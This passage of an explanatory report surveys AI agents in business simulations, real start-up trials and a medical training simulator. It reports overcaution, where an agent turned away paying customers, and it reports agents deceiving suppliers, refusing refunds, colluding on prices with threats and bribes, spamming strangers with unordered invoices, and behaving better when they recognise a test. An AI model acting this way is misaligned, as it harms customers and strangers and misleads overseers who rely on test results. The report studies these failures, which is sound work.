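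One set of runs shows what the map changed. Three agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast faced the same first crisis. In month 31, the agent without help had $14.2 million after losing about $7.4 million in a month, but it saw no risk of bankruptcy. It asked for money a month later, then tried to ask again while the first request was pending, which the rules forbid. An agent with a running summary of events noticed the danger but asked for $18 instead of $18 million. The agent with the map asked for money in month 27, received $28.8 million in month 30, immediately asked for more, and survived to the end.

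A map like this still leaves the model to choose the timing and size of its requests, so it is not quite a fixed rule. But it is short, and a newcomer to finance could follow nearly all of it. Gemini 3.5 Flash apparently had enough knowledge to keep the company alive but lacked a routine for applying it. Beer game players who forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received might benefit from a similar routine.

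### Too cautious or too bold

GPT-5.4's inaction fits a pattern in another simulation. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to move money between the divisions of invented companies. In each of 13 scenarios, the finance, technology, operations and marketing chiefs gave conflicting advice. The models' plans mostly obeyed the rules, but the most common fault was moving too little money, in 21 of the 65 plans.

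In one scenario, a division had a fast-growing market, but the company had heavy debts and only about eight months of cash left. The marketing chief wanted to move 20% to 25% of the company's resources, and the finance chief warned that a large shift could alarm lenders. GPT-OSS-20B moved 12% and scored 85 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku largely followed the marketing chief, moved 21% and scored 54. In another scenario, the market for a favoured division had shrunk by 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% and scored 35, while Qwen-Plus moved 22% and scored 88.

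So the same model was too bold in one case and too timid in the other, which suggests it had trouble telling the two situations apart. The evidence is thin. Each model tried each scenario once, the models were small or old, and no people took part. Dai and colleagues wrote the scoring rules, so a low score may only mean that a model's strategy differed from the one they preferred. Like the Marines in the ShadowBox study, the models were never shown how their choices would have turned out.

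University of Cambridge researchers described a similar comparison in *Harvard Business Review* in 2024. GPT-4o and human players each ran a simulated car company. GPT-4o beat the best people on most measures, but the game's virtual board fired it sooner because it pursued growth aggressively and coped badly with sudden shocks. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its weakness was roughly the opposite of GPT-5.4's. Neither result supports the claim that agents in general are timid or reckless.

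### Agents against fixed rules

Two other simulations compare agents with a rule, which EnterpriseArena did not do. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a software start-up for 500 days, beginning with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay. It has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and social media posts.

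Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million in the best of their three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 won many customers early and later lost them all, while Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller number and continued adjusting its strategy until late in the run. A program that followed fixed rules, with no language model, beat every model. This makes it more plausible that a rule could have matched the professionals in EnterpriseArena, although running a start-up involves many more decisions than when to raise money.

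The newest models do better against fixed rules. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) put eight companies in one market for 500 days, each with $500,000 in cash. Each agent faced rivals that responded to its prices and spending. Across 24 results for each player, GPT-6 Astra made an average profit of about $117,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol about $98,000. Qwen 3.8 Max made $8,000, but its average was a loss in some repeat runs. A fixed rule lost $47,000, and the other five models lost more.

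GPT-6 Astra seems to have succeeded partly by repeatedly cutting stock and capacity it didn't need. GPT-5.6 Sol spent more on marketing and capacity to win sales, then cut back as demand weakened. Both kept adjusting their spending to what customers were buying, which GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B had failed to do with the lender's cash. The rule that the two leading models beat was a fairly demanding benchmark, because Yan and colleagues had chosen it by testing candidates in 75 simulated markets.

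## A simulated vending business and fifteen real start-ups

GPT-6 Astra, the most profitable agent in CEO Arena, also turned $500 into about $15,500 in a year in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. In December 2026 Andon Labs published a harder trial, in which a newer version of that model and two other models started fifteen businesses with real customers. All fifteen lost money. The two tests differ in almost everything, including their length, so these losses may not mean that skill in a simulator is of little use in the market.

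### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a vending machine on a San Francisco street for a simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email and moves the goods from its storeroom to the machine. It can also take notes and set reminders. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. An agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a full run.

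Andon Labs added difficulties it had met with real machines. Some suppliers quote outrageous prices or agree to one deal and deliver another, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. In its summary, *Vending-Bench 2*, the research group Epoch AI describes the test mainly as a measure of reliability over long periods.

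In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. By mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs' trend line for the best Western models rises by $822 a month. But newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, almost $2,000 less than Claude Opus 5.

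The best agents use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy cheaply. Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth in November with $9,628, paid about 40% more for the same goods because it placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. If a drink sells for $2.50 and normally costs $1.50, paying 40% more cuts the profit from $1.00 to 40 cents.

These scores are hard to compare with a skilled human's. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a summary of a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Opus 4 beat a human baseline on the original, simpler Vending-Bench in May 2025. But the test has no maximum score, and that baseline doesn't show how much a skilled operator could earn in the newer version.

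### Lies and price-fixing

In July 2026 Andon Labs called Claude Opus 5 "the best AI capitalist we've tested". The agent had made some of its money dishonestly, by showing suppliers fake quotes from their competitors and refusing refunds (Novak, *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, 2026).

It also colluded with its rivals in the Arena, a version of the test in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Opus 5 at first objected that price-fixing is illegal under the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed it. When GPT-5.6 Sol refused, Opus 5 tried threats and bribes. It broke 11 truces by undercutting the other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one.

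*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes an episode in which GPT-5.6 Sol was the first to cheat. The agents were all paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

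An agent could raise its profit by slightly undercutting the others. Suppose three machines sell a total of 90 bottles a day. If they all charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each makes a daily profit of 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. An agent that charges $2.14 and attracts every customer makes 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, at least until the others respond. Management answered every complaint with the same noncommittal message and never intervened, so the agents risked retaliation only from each other.

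Andon Labs tested three newer models in September and found less collusion but a lot of lying. Its report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
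| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, refused refunds, and proposed or joined a cartel in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

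One of Opus 5.5's lies shows how much money such conduct can earn. The agent was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. The agent then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. Over 5,000 sodas, saving 35 cents on each would add $1,750 to the final balance.

That $1,750 adds to the bank balance just as money from a better choice of drinks would. Refusing a refund also leaves the balance higher by the full amount, although a real customer might dispute the charge or warn other people. The balance alone therefore doesn't show whether a manager was shrewd or dishonest. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that an agent can score very well without lying, but agents are told that only the balance counts, and dishonesty seldom has bad consequences in the simulation.

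This would matter even more if a developer used the balance as a reward, because training would then reinforce any lie that increased it. Andon Labs believes something similar has already happened. Novak reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse at the test than Opus 4.6 after Anthropic removed training in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents. Andon Labs says this training had made Opus 4.6 both more profitable and less honest. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive evidence that practice at business teaches bad habits along with good ones.

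A lie in a simulation may also mean less than a lie in a real negotiation. Fable 5.2 knew that it was in a test and recalled details from a paper about the test. When a supplier went bust, it suspected a set-up. An agent that thinks it is playing a game might bluff more freely, as an honest person does at poker, or it might behave better because it thinks someone is watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some support to the second possibility. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt also said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The study was quick and tested only one change to the prompt, but it gives a reason to distrust good conduct in any test that an agent recognises.

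### Fifteen real businesses

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a market trial in which Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each. The agents had to think of an idea, build a website and find customers. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, email and a web browser. Agents were not allowed to send unsolicited sales messages. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

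Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, usually shortened to MMM-Bench, lists the sales and losses of each business. Together with the revenue figures that Faisal reports, they give these results:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
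| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The true losses were larger, because these figures leave out the cost of running the models.

Astra came first because Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit and Astra spent the least. An agent that had left all its money in the bank would have done better than all fifteen businesses. Astra spent only about $65 per business on advertising. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too literally.

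Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. Andon Labs thinks this conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). The conclusion was correct for those 77 hours, but Astra had spent too little to learn whether anyone wanted its products. In the simulated lender, GPT-5.4 was similarly passive and went bankrupt every time. Passivity is the most profitable strategy over three days because a new business usually has to spend money before it finds its customers.

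Fable was the only model that sold steadily, and it refused to enter a false date of birth on a form. Neon completed several tasks that the other models had handed to a person, but it twice made up a date of birth and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Ranking the models by profit hides these differences, much as it does in the simulation.

### How the funeral business lost $503

Fable's largest loss came from Same Day Funeral Programs, which sold funeral programmes at short notice. The idea looks sensible because a family arranging a funeral has a fixed date, little time and good reason to pay someone else to get the programme right.

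The agent advertised on Google, which brought in all 12 of the trial's sales. Two customers paid a total of $338 and the business lost $503, so it must have spent $841. If nearly all of that went on advertising, the business spent about $420 to find each customer, who paid $169 on average.

Part of the problem was that too few visitors bought anything. Across its businesses, Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal says about 4% is typical for businesses run by people. If the funeral site matched Fable's average, its two sales came from about 118 clicks costing roughly $7 each. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced an average of 4.7 orders, worth about $795 in total. The business would then have lost only $46, plus the cost of producing the extra programmes.

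This estimate is rough, because there were only two sales and the 4% may come from established businesses with customer reviews and well-tested websites. But it suggests that the idea had a chance. The agent needed a more persuasive website, cheaper clicks or a higher price, and it had little time in three days to find out which would work.

Another of Fable's businesses, Rescheck Desk, came closer to breaking even. It sold reports that builders need for energy-code permits. It made four sales totalling $316 and lost $134, so its income covered about 70% of its costs, compared with 40% for the funeral business. With a few more weeks, a manager could have moved money from the funeral business to Rescheck Desk.

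### Seven agents with $300 each

Agents also made no profit in a second trial, but it is weaker evidence of whether they can run a business. In August 2026 the company Bottleneck Labs gave seven models 72 hours, $300 each and a computer, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) reports that none of them earned anything from a customer. Together they spent about $360 on their businesses, and their model fees came to around $2,800.

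Almost all the agents chose to sleep through most of the trial, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Together the agents attracted only 11 genuine visitors, so the trial provides almost no evidence of whether people would have bought their products.

Some agents looked for customers in ways that a sensible manager would have ruled out. Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's software for problems, but email providers blocked it for sending too many messages. It then sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company would deliver those by email. The agent had considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them so many offers to rewrite their CVs that one complained in public. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents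 and cancelled the invoices.

The company had set no rule against unsolicited messages, and each model had only one run. But the misconduct matters because these two agents bothered hundreds of real people who had never agreed to take part, whereas the suppliers deceived in the vending simulation were invented.

GPT-5.6 Sol had done no better in an earlier trial, although it made over $9,000 in Vending-Bench 2. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent ran a working phone app for 24 hours and gained five users but no new revenue. To raise the user count, it spent $99.50 on a campaign that paid testers to try the app. It also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, which was too often to learn from so few users whether any price worked.

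### What the vending simulation leaves out

Fable 5.2 took both of Andon Labs' tests, so its results can be compared directly. It made about $9,100 in a simulated year, an average of $25 a day, or $80 every 77 hours. A vending agent would also spend part of its first 77 hours waiting for stock. So even if the real market were as profitable as the simulation, a 77-hour trial might well end in a loss.

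The market was also harder in ways that more time might not fix. The simulation's designers decided that people would walk past the machine and want a drink. Fable recalled from the paper that every product has a usual level of sales, a reference price and a measure of how strongly customers react to price changes. An agent doesn't know those numbers at first, but it can try a price, watch sales and adjust. A start-up, by contrast, may have chosen something nobody wants, and it has to pay for almost every visitor.

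Weak demand also makes feedback scarce. A vending agent sees sales every day, but ten of the fifteen real businesses never made a sale, and a lack of sales is hard to interpret. If 2% of visitors would buy a product, a site will have no sales after 50 clicks about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). If 4% would buy, the chance is still about 13%. An agent with no sales after 50 clicks therefore risks abandoning a good idea if it gives up and wasting money if it continues.

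The simulated agent also starts with a well-understood product, and its main decisions are what to stock, where to buy it and how much to charge. MMM-Bench also required choosing a business and persuading strangers to trust a new website. It involved forms, identity checks and terms of service, which the simulated agent doesn't face when it orders stock by email.

The clarity of the score probably explains less. Andon Labs judged both tests by money, and the vending agents knew that only their final balance counted. A real owner would also care about reputation and future customers, but a loss over 77 hours is very weak evidence about either.

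Project Vend's recovery suggests that agents can do well with real customers when the product and demand are familiar, although people had also improved the agent's tools and procedures.

### Testing transfer fairly

Neither Vending-Bench 2 nor MMM-Bench tests whether simulated practice helps, because the models' weights did not change. A fair test would start with two copies of a model and train only one in the simulator. Both would then run real vending machines with the same tools, budget and choice of products. Andon Labs could assign sites at random and let the machines run for several months, so that each agent had time to learn from its sales.

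Human managers should run some of the machines under the same conditions, and a simple reordering rule should run others. An independent reviewer should check the agents' messages and refunds, so that extra profit gained by deceiving suppliers doesn't count as better judgement.

The test would need far more than five businesses per group. A single business accounted for half of Fable's total loss in MMM-Bench. If results varied as much as they did among Fable's and Astra's businesses, the researchers would need about 30 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a $100 difference in average profit. Fewer might be enough for businesses with steadier profits, such as vending machines on similar streets.

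If the trained copy did better, the next step would be to give both copies an unfamiliar business, such as a flower stall. Flowers wilt, and demand jumps on a few days of the year, so the agents could not simply repeat what had worked with canned drinks.

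## An AI doctor trained on simulated patients

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) at Google ran a similar comparison in medicine. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, on consultations with simulated patients, and compared it with the original. The trained agent questioned patients more thoroughly and missed fewer signs of danger. But neither agent treated a real patient, and the researchers did not compare either agent with human doctors.

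### One training consultation

Each case begins as a written record. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes it around a complaint and a correct diagnosis, drawing on a published collection of diseases and their symptoms. Gemini then checks the record for errors, such as a disease the patient is too young to have. The researchers produced about 57,000 cases this way.

One record describes Wendi, a 33-year-old office administrator whose lips began to swell the night before. She has no hives or itching. Two weeks earlier she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause this kind of swelling. Another copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash plays Wendi. Its instructions are to be polite but terse, and to name the drug only if the doctor asks which blood pressure medicine she takes, not in response to a general question like "Anything else I should know?"

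In a sample consultation, the agent first asked Wendi about her breathing and her tongue, because a swollen airway can kill. It then asked when the swelling had started, whether she had a rash, and whether she took any medication, specifically for blood pressure. Wendi said she took a pill. The agent asked what it was called and how long she had been taking it, and she answered both questions.

After asking about other possible causes, the agent used its tools to submit its conclusions. It sent Wendi to emergency care, diagnosed swelling caused by lisinopril and ranked the alternatives. It planned to stop the drug, monitor her airway and switch her to another type of blood pressure medicine. It also wrote a clinical note. The consultation took 16 turns, and the software allows up to 60 turns of dialogue and 8 tool calls.

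The agent's question about blood pressure drugs decided the case. A doctor would ask about them specifically only after recognising that one might cause swelling without hives, so the agent seems to have suspected a cause and looked for the cue that would confirm it.

Many of the simulated patients are harder to interview than Wendi. If the agent asks several questions at once, the patient answers only the first. A patient with little medical knowledge may call a medicine "the little white heart pill". In 5,000 cases, the diagnosis depends on one fact the patient withholds, such as their job, a recent trip or how suddenly a headache came on. Another 2,583 cases are adversarial, meaning the patient actively makes safe care difficult. For example, someone having a heart attack may play down the pain and refuse to go to hospital. At the highest difficulty, the patient keeps up a deception over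 several turns, even when the agent asks directly.

### From a score to a change in the model

When the consultation ends, Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the transcript and the agent's documents with the record. It gives each of six parts of the work a score between 0 and 1, and the software combines them:

reward = 3 × [3/9 × management + 2/9 × diagnosis + 1/9 × (history-taking + communication + documentation + style)] − penalties.

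The agent loses 2 points for inventing medical facts and 3 for recommending a harmful treatment. In adversarial cases, it also loses 3 points for missing a red flag, a sign that the patient may be in danger. An agent that earned 0.75 on every part would have 2.25 points, but a missed red flag would reduce that to −0.75. The agent also loses points for consultations longer than 30 turns, because without this penalty it worked through every symptom it could think of.

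The agent attempts each patient's case several times, and training reinforces what it did in the attempts that scored above average. If asking Wendi for the name of the drug leads to the right diagnosis, attempts that include the question tend to score higher, so the agent becomes more likely to ask it.

History-taking was the agent's weakest skill at the start and improved fastest. Over the first 100 training steps, the typical consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23.

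### What the practice changed

Liévin and colleagues first tested both agents on 200 ordinary and 200 adversarial cases that neither had seen. In the adversarial cases they found:

| Measure | Original model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis (at least 4 out of 5) | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Recommended something harmful | 21.5% | 16.5% |
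| Judged the case less urgent than it was | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The trained agent missed red flags in 63 cases instead of 91, a 31% fall that is too large to put down to chance. The gain in diagnosis is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty if the two sets of results were independent. In ordinary cases, good diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%. The trained agent still missed a red flag in nearly a third of the adversarial cases, which would be alarming in a clinic.

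These figures come from the same kind of cases and the same grading scheme as the training, so they mainly confirm that the agent learned to do what it was rewarded for. A comparison by board-certified physicians is better evidence. Clinicians wrote the cases for this comparison, and both agents used instructions and software that experts had tuned for the original model. The physicians read pairs of consultations without knowing which agent had conducted each one. They preferred the trained agent's consultation in 85 of 97 cases (87.6%) and the original agent's in 10.

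The physicians preferred the trained agent most strongly for how completely it gathered information, where it won 90.7% of the comparisons. It won 66.0% on diagnosis. On the safety of the treatment plan, more than half the comparisons were ties. An automated grader had given both agents almost perfect marks for diagnosis across the 299 cases from which the researchers drew this sample. The physicians were therefore mostly choosing between two agents that had reached a sensible diagnosis, one of which had been more thorough. A thorough transcript also looks impressive whether or not the extra questions would have changed the patient's outcome.

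### Unfamiliar patients and specialties

The researchers also tested the agent on cases from outside its training. In AMIE Mx, a test built for an earlier Google medical agent, each of 120 simulated patients returns for two follow-up visits, but the agent had practised only single visits. The researchers also gave it 300 cancer cases written by oncologists, though it had never seen a cancer case before. Finally, they used AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, two older tests that have different simulated patients and count correct diagnoses. Neither was used in training, although Schmidgall had also led the work on AgentClinic.

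| Test | Cases | Measure | Original model | Trained agent | Reported as significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE Mx | 120 | Management reasoning | 80.1% | 88.4% | Yes |
| AMIE Mx | 120 | Communication | 83.7% | 92.2% | Yes |
| AMIE Mx | 120 | Following guidelines | 84.2% | 86.7% | Yes |
| AMIE Mx | 120 | Diagnosis and management | 90.4% | 90.7% | No |
| Oncology | 300 | Cases with the better overall score | 18.6% | 42.9% | Yes |
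| AgentClinic, exam-style cases | 215 | Correct diagnosis | 81.4% | 85.6% | No |
| AgentClinic, hospital records | 200 | Correct diagnosis | 53.5% | 60.0% | No |
| CRAFT-MD, after an interview | 1,273 | Correct diagnosis | 58.1% | 62.8% | No |
| CRAFT-MD, full case supplied | 1,273 | Correct diagnosis | 81.3% | 84.5% | No |

The AI doctor improved most at managing patients over time, communicating with them and covering everything a cancer specialist would want covered. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also graded the training, rated all three. The gains are weaker on tests that only count correct diagnoses. Given the number of cases, the gain on the CRAFT-MD interviews is probably more than luck, although the researchers don't count it as significant.

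Oncologists who compared 100 of the cancer consultations without knowing which agent was which also found the trained agent's questions better targeted. However, it often asked several at once, which could overwhelm someone who has just learned that they may have cancer. It did this even though the training simulator answered only the first question when asked several together.

### Settling on a diagnosis too early

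Many diagnostic errors involve premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests. The patient had acute leukaemia, which a blood count would have revealed.

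People do this too. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 58 medical students diagnosed 12 written cases, some of which included a striking but misleading detail. When the detail came at the beginning, average accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11, and the students spent about 11% less time on each word. They seem to have settled on a diagnosis early and skimmed the rest. The researchers had told them to work quickly and that first impressions are often right, which may have made the effect larger.

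Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure of judgement or of knowledge. Al Essa and colleagues blame a lack of knowledge, because in their earlier work doctors who knew how to tell similar diseases apart were not misled. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, doubts that premature closure causes errors and thinks it may only be a name for how a wrong diagnosis comes about. He points out that the misleading detail was real evidence for the wrong disease, so even a perfectly rational doctor would have given it some weight.

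Researchers can separate the two explanations more cleanly with language models. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, presented 1,050 cases to nine models, one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could submit a diagnosis or wait for the next. Three other language models had agreed on when the evidence in each case became sufficient. All nine models often answered at the wrong time, some too early and others too late. When the researchers held back early answers until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy in those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points.

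The models' knowledge was the same whether they answered early or late. They could often identify the disease from the full evidence but failed to detect when some of it was missing. Longer reasoning didn't help, as seven of the models still submitted too early in at least 94% of cases when they reasoned before answering. However, waiting carried no penalty in this experiment, whereas a real doctor must weigh the value of another test against its cost and the delay.

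Models show a related weakness on exam questions. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice questions, and five leading models still chose a wrong answer 55% to 81% of the time. Instructing the models to be careful reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

If simulated practice makes an agent less prone to premature closure, it has probably improved the agent's judgement about when it knows enough. The ResidencyRL results fit this explanation fairly well. The largest gains were in asking about medicines, work, travel and habits. On CRAFT-MD, when given the whole case and a list of possible answers, the trained agent did no better than the original (93.7% against 94.2%), so it doesn't seem to have learned much new medicine.

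Other results from CRAFT-MD are less favourable. When the agents had to name the disease without a list to choose from, the original agent scored 23.2 points lower after interviewing the patient than when given the full case. Training narrowed that gap only to 21.7 points, so most of the improvement also appeared when the agent was given the full case. The agent may have become better at weighing evidence as well as gathering it, but it remained much worse at diagnosing patients it had to interview.

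The trained agent had apparently learned which questions were worth asking, rather than a crude rule such as always asking more. Liévin and colleagues showed the original model five of the best consultations from training and asked it to carry on in the same way. It then held longer conversations than the trained agent, averaging 22.3 turns against 19.9, but scored lower on history-taking, management and diagnosis.

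A doctor should sometimes ask fewer questions. In one of the physicians' cases, a 64-year-old man had twice lost the ability to speak properly that morning, which suggested an impending stroke. The original model asked one set of questions and ended the conversation. Its note listed high blood pressure and diabetes, which the patient did have but the model had never asked about. The trained agent asked about his conditions, medicines and family over about ten turns before sending him to hospital. The reviewing physician preferred the trained agent's approach but wondered whether it would be better to send such a patient to hospital immediately.

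Feng and colleagues also improved models' diagnoses without further training. They built software that makes a model cite evidence for its diagnosis and checks that evidence before letting it answer. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points across five models.

### Lessons stored as text

In the earlier *Agent Hospital* (2024), Li, Lai and colleagues at Tsinghua University had a doctor agent learn from simulated patients without changing the model's weights. Language models played the patients, nurses and doctors in a virtual hospital. When the doctor agent diagnosed a patient correctly, the software stored the case. When the agent was wrong, it saw the right answer and wrote a rule to avoid repeating the mistake. The software kept the rule only if it worked when tested. For each new patient, the agent received the most similar past cases and the most relevant rules.

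After seeing up to 20,000 patients in each of 21 departments, the agents had improved their accuracy on new simulated patients from 77.0% to 95.3%. However, accuracy in cardiology dropped for a while after about 12,000 patients, perhaps because the agent had stored some unhelpful lessons.

Much of this gain seems to have been specific to the simulator. On US medical licensing questions, the stored experience raised GPT-3.5's score from 58.3% to 74.3%, but Medprompt, an existing prompting method, reached 73.8% with the same model and no simulated hospital. Stronger models, which already knew most of the answers, gained less. GPT-4o improved by 4 points and o1-preview by about 1.

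The doctor agents in Agent Hospital also received the patient's symptoms and test results before making a diagnosis, so they got no practice at drawing facts out of a reluctant patient, the skill that ResidencyRL improved most. Storing lessons as text has the advantage that a human doctor can read a bad rule and delete it, which nobody can do with a change to billions of weights. Li and colleagues still listed the fixed model as a limitation. The approach remains in use, and *OpenHospital* (2026) reports that doctor agents which reflected on their cases raised their diagnosis scores from 48.1% to 57.3% over 22 rounds of practice.

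### Gemini in every role

In ResidencyRL, Gemini models wrote the cases, played the patients, acted as the doctor and graded the work. If the models share an error about a disease, the patient will show the wrong symptoms, the agent will still give the expected diagnosis and the grader will mark it correct. A physician might notice the error, but physicians saw only a small sample.

The grader is also biased towards the agent that trained on its scores. In the 12 cases where physicians did not prefer the trained agent, the grader still typically scored it higher than the original agent. The difference was about half as large as in the other cases, so the grader's scores do partly reflect quality.

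Simulated people are usually too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people in customer-service conversations. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected to mistakes, which made the agents look more capable than they were. ResidencyRL's reticent patients partly correct this. But a patient who has exactly one secret, and reveals it when asked the right question, is also artificial. An agent could learn to look for one secret, when real patients may have none or several.

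The simulator also makes ordinary mistakes. According to her record, Wendi drinks at weekends, but she said no when the agent asked whether she smoked, drank or took drugs. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) lists invented details and inconsistent characters among the known problems of patients played by language models. Physicians still judged 99 of 100 ResidencyRL test consultations realistic, but they were judging text. A doctor in the room also sees how a patient walks and breathes, as Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) note in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

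A post on X presented the 87.6% preference as proof that doctors were obsolete. Black Dot Research's *Does a new AI study mean doctors are being made obsolete?* (2026) rated that claim false. The physicians had compared the agent only with an untrained version of itself. Clinicians had interviewed simulated patients while preparing the test cases, but the researchers did not score those interviews against the agent's. To learn whether the agent has a senior doctor's judgement, they would need to score its interviews against those of senior doctors, and then follow what happens to real patients.

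### Why medicine suits simulation

Even so, a simulated clinic is easier to build than a simulated market, because doctors have spent centuries describing diseases and agreeing on what to call them. A designer can choose a disease, look up its symptoms and create a patient whose correct diagnosis is known. Published case reports and hospital records supply more cases for testing. To simulate the funeral-programme business that Claude Fable 5.2 ran at a loss, a designer would have had to invent how many people wanted the product and what they would pay, and the agent would have learned from those made-up figures.

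A consultation is also short, and the doctor's questions don't change the disease, whereas a shop's prices change what its customers and rivals do next. The simulator can even give better feedback than a hospital, where, as Li and colleagues point out, doctors often never hear whether a treatment worked.

These advantages apply mostly to diagnosis. ResidencyRL doesn't simulate what happens after treatment, so Wendi's swelling never goes down or gets worse. The grader can judge only whether the management plan looks right, though management counts for more of the reward than diagnosis.

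## Training agents in thousands of generated workplaces

ResidencyRL trained an agent for one kind of job, and its designers could draw on centuries of medical knowledge. An agent meant for general business work would need to practise in many companies, and writing the software for each one by hand is slow. Several research teams therefore use language models to generate simulated companies, a thousand or more at a time. Agents that practise in them get better at office tasks that other people wrote. The evidence that they improve at unfamiliar kinds of work is weaker, and they seem to be learning partly how to satisfy the grader.

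### How to build a company

Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *AGENTMERCURY*, generated 4,783 simulated businesses across 14 industries and 50 countries. Each starts from a short scenario, which might describe a Portuguese firm that leases delivery vans. Software then chooses the services the firm uses, such as email, customer records and billing, and designs database tables for them. It fills the tables with invented employees, customers and invoices, and adds tools that let an agent search, read and update the records.

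It also writes rules that connect the services. At the van firm, a rule might say that when a customer cancels, someone must stop the billing and tell the account manager. The billing system doesn't do this automatically, so the agent has to. The rule appears in the company's documents, where the agent can find it, and in the checker as a database query.

The software then writes tasks for the company. A sales manager might ask the agent to deal with a customer who has just cancelled. When the agent finishes, the checker looks in the database for whether the billing has stopped and whether there is an email to the account manager. The agent can't pass these checks just by telling the sales manager that everything is done. A task has 5.4 checks on average, and the reward depends mainly on the share the agent passes.

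In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked in a different order. For their Agent World Model, GPT-5 first wrote 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, and ten tasks for each. It then designed the database and tools those tasks needed. A typical workplace has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and generating 100 workplaces cost about $57.

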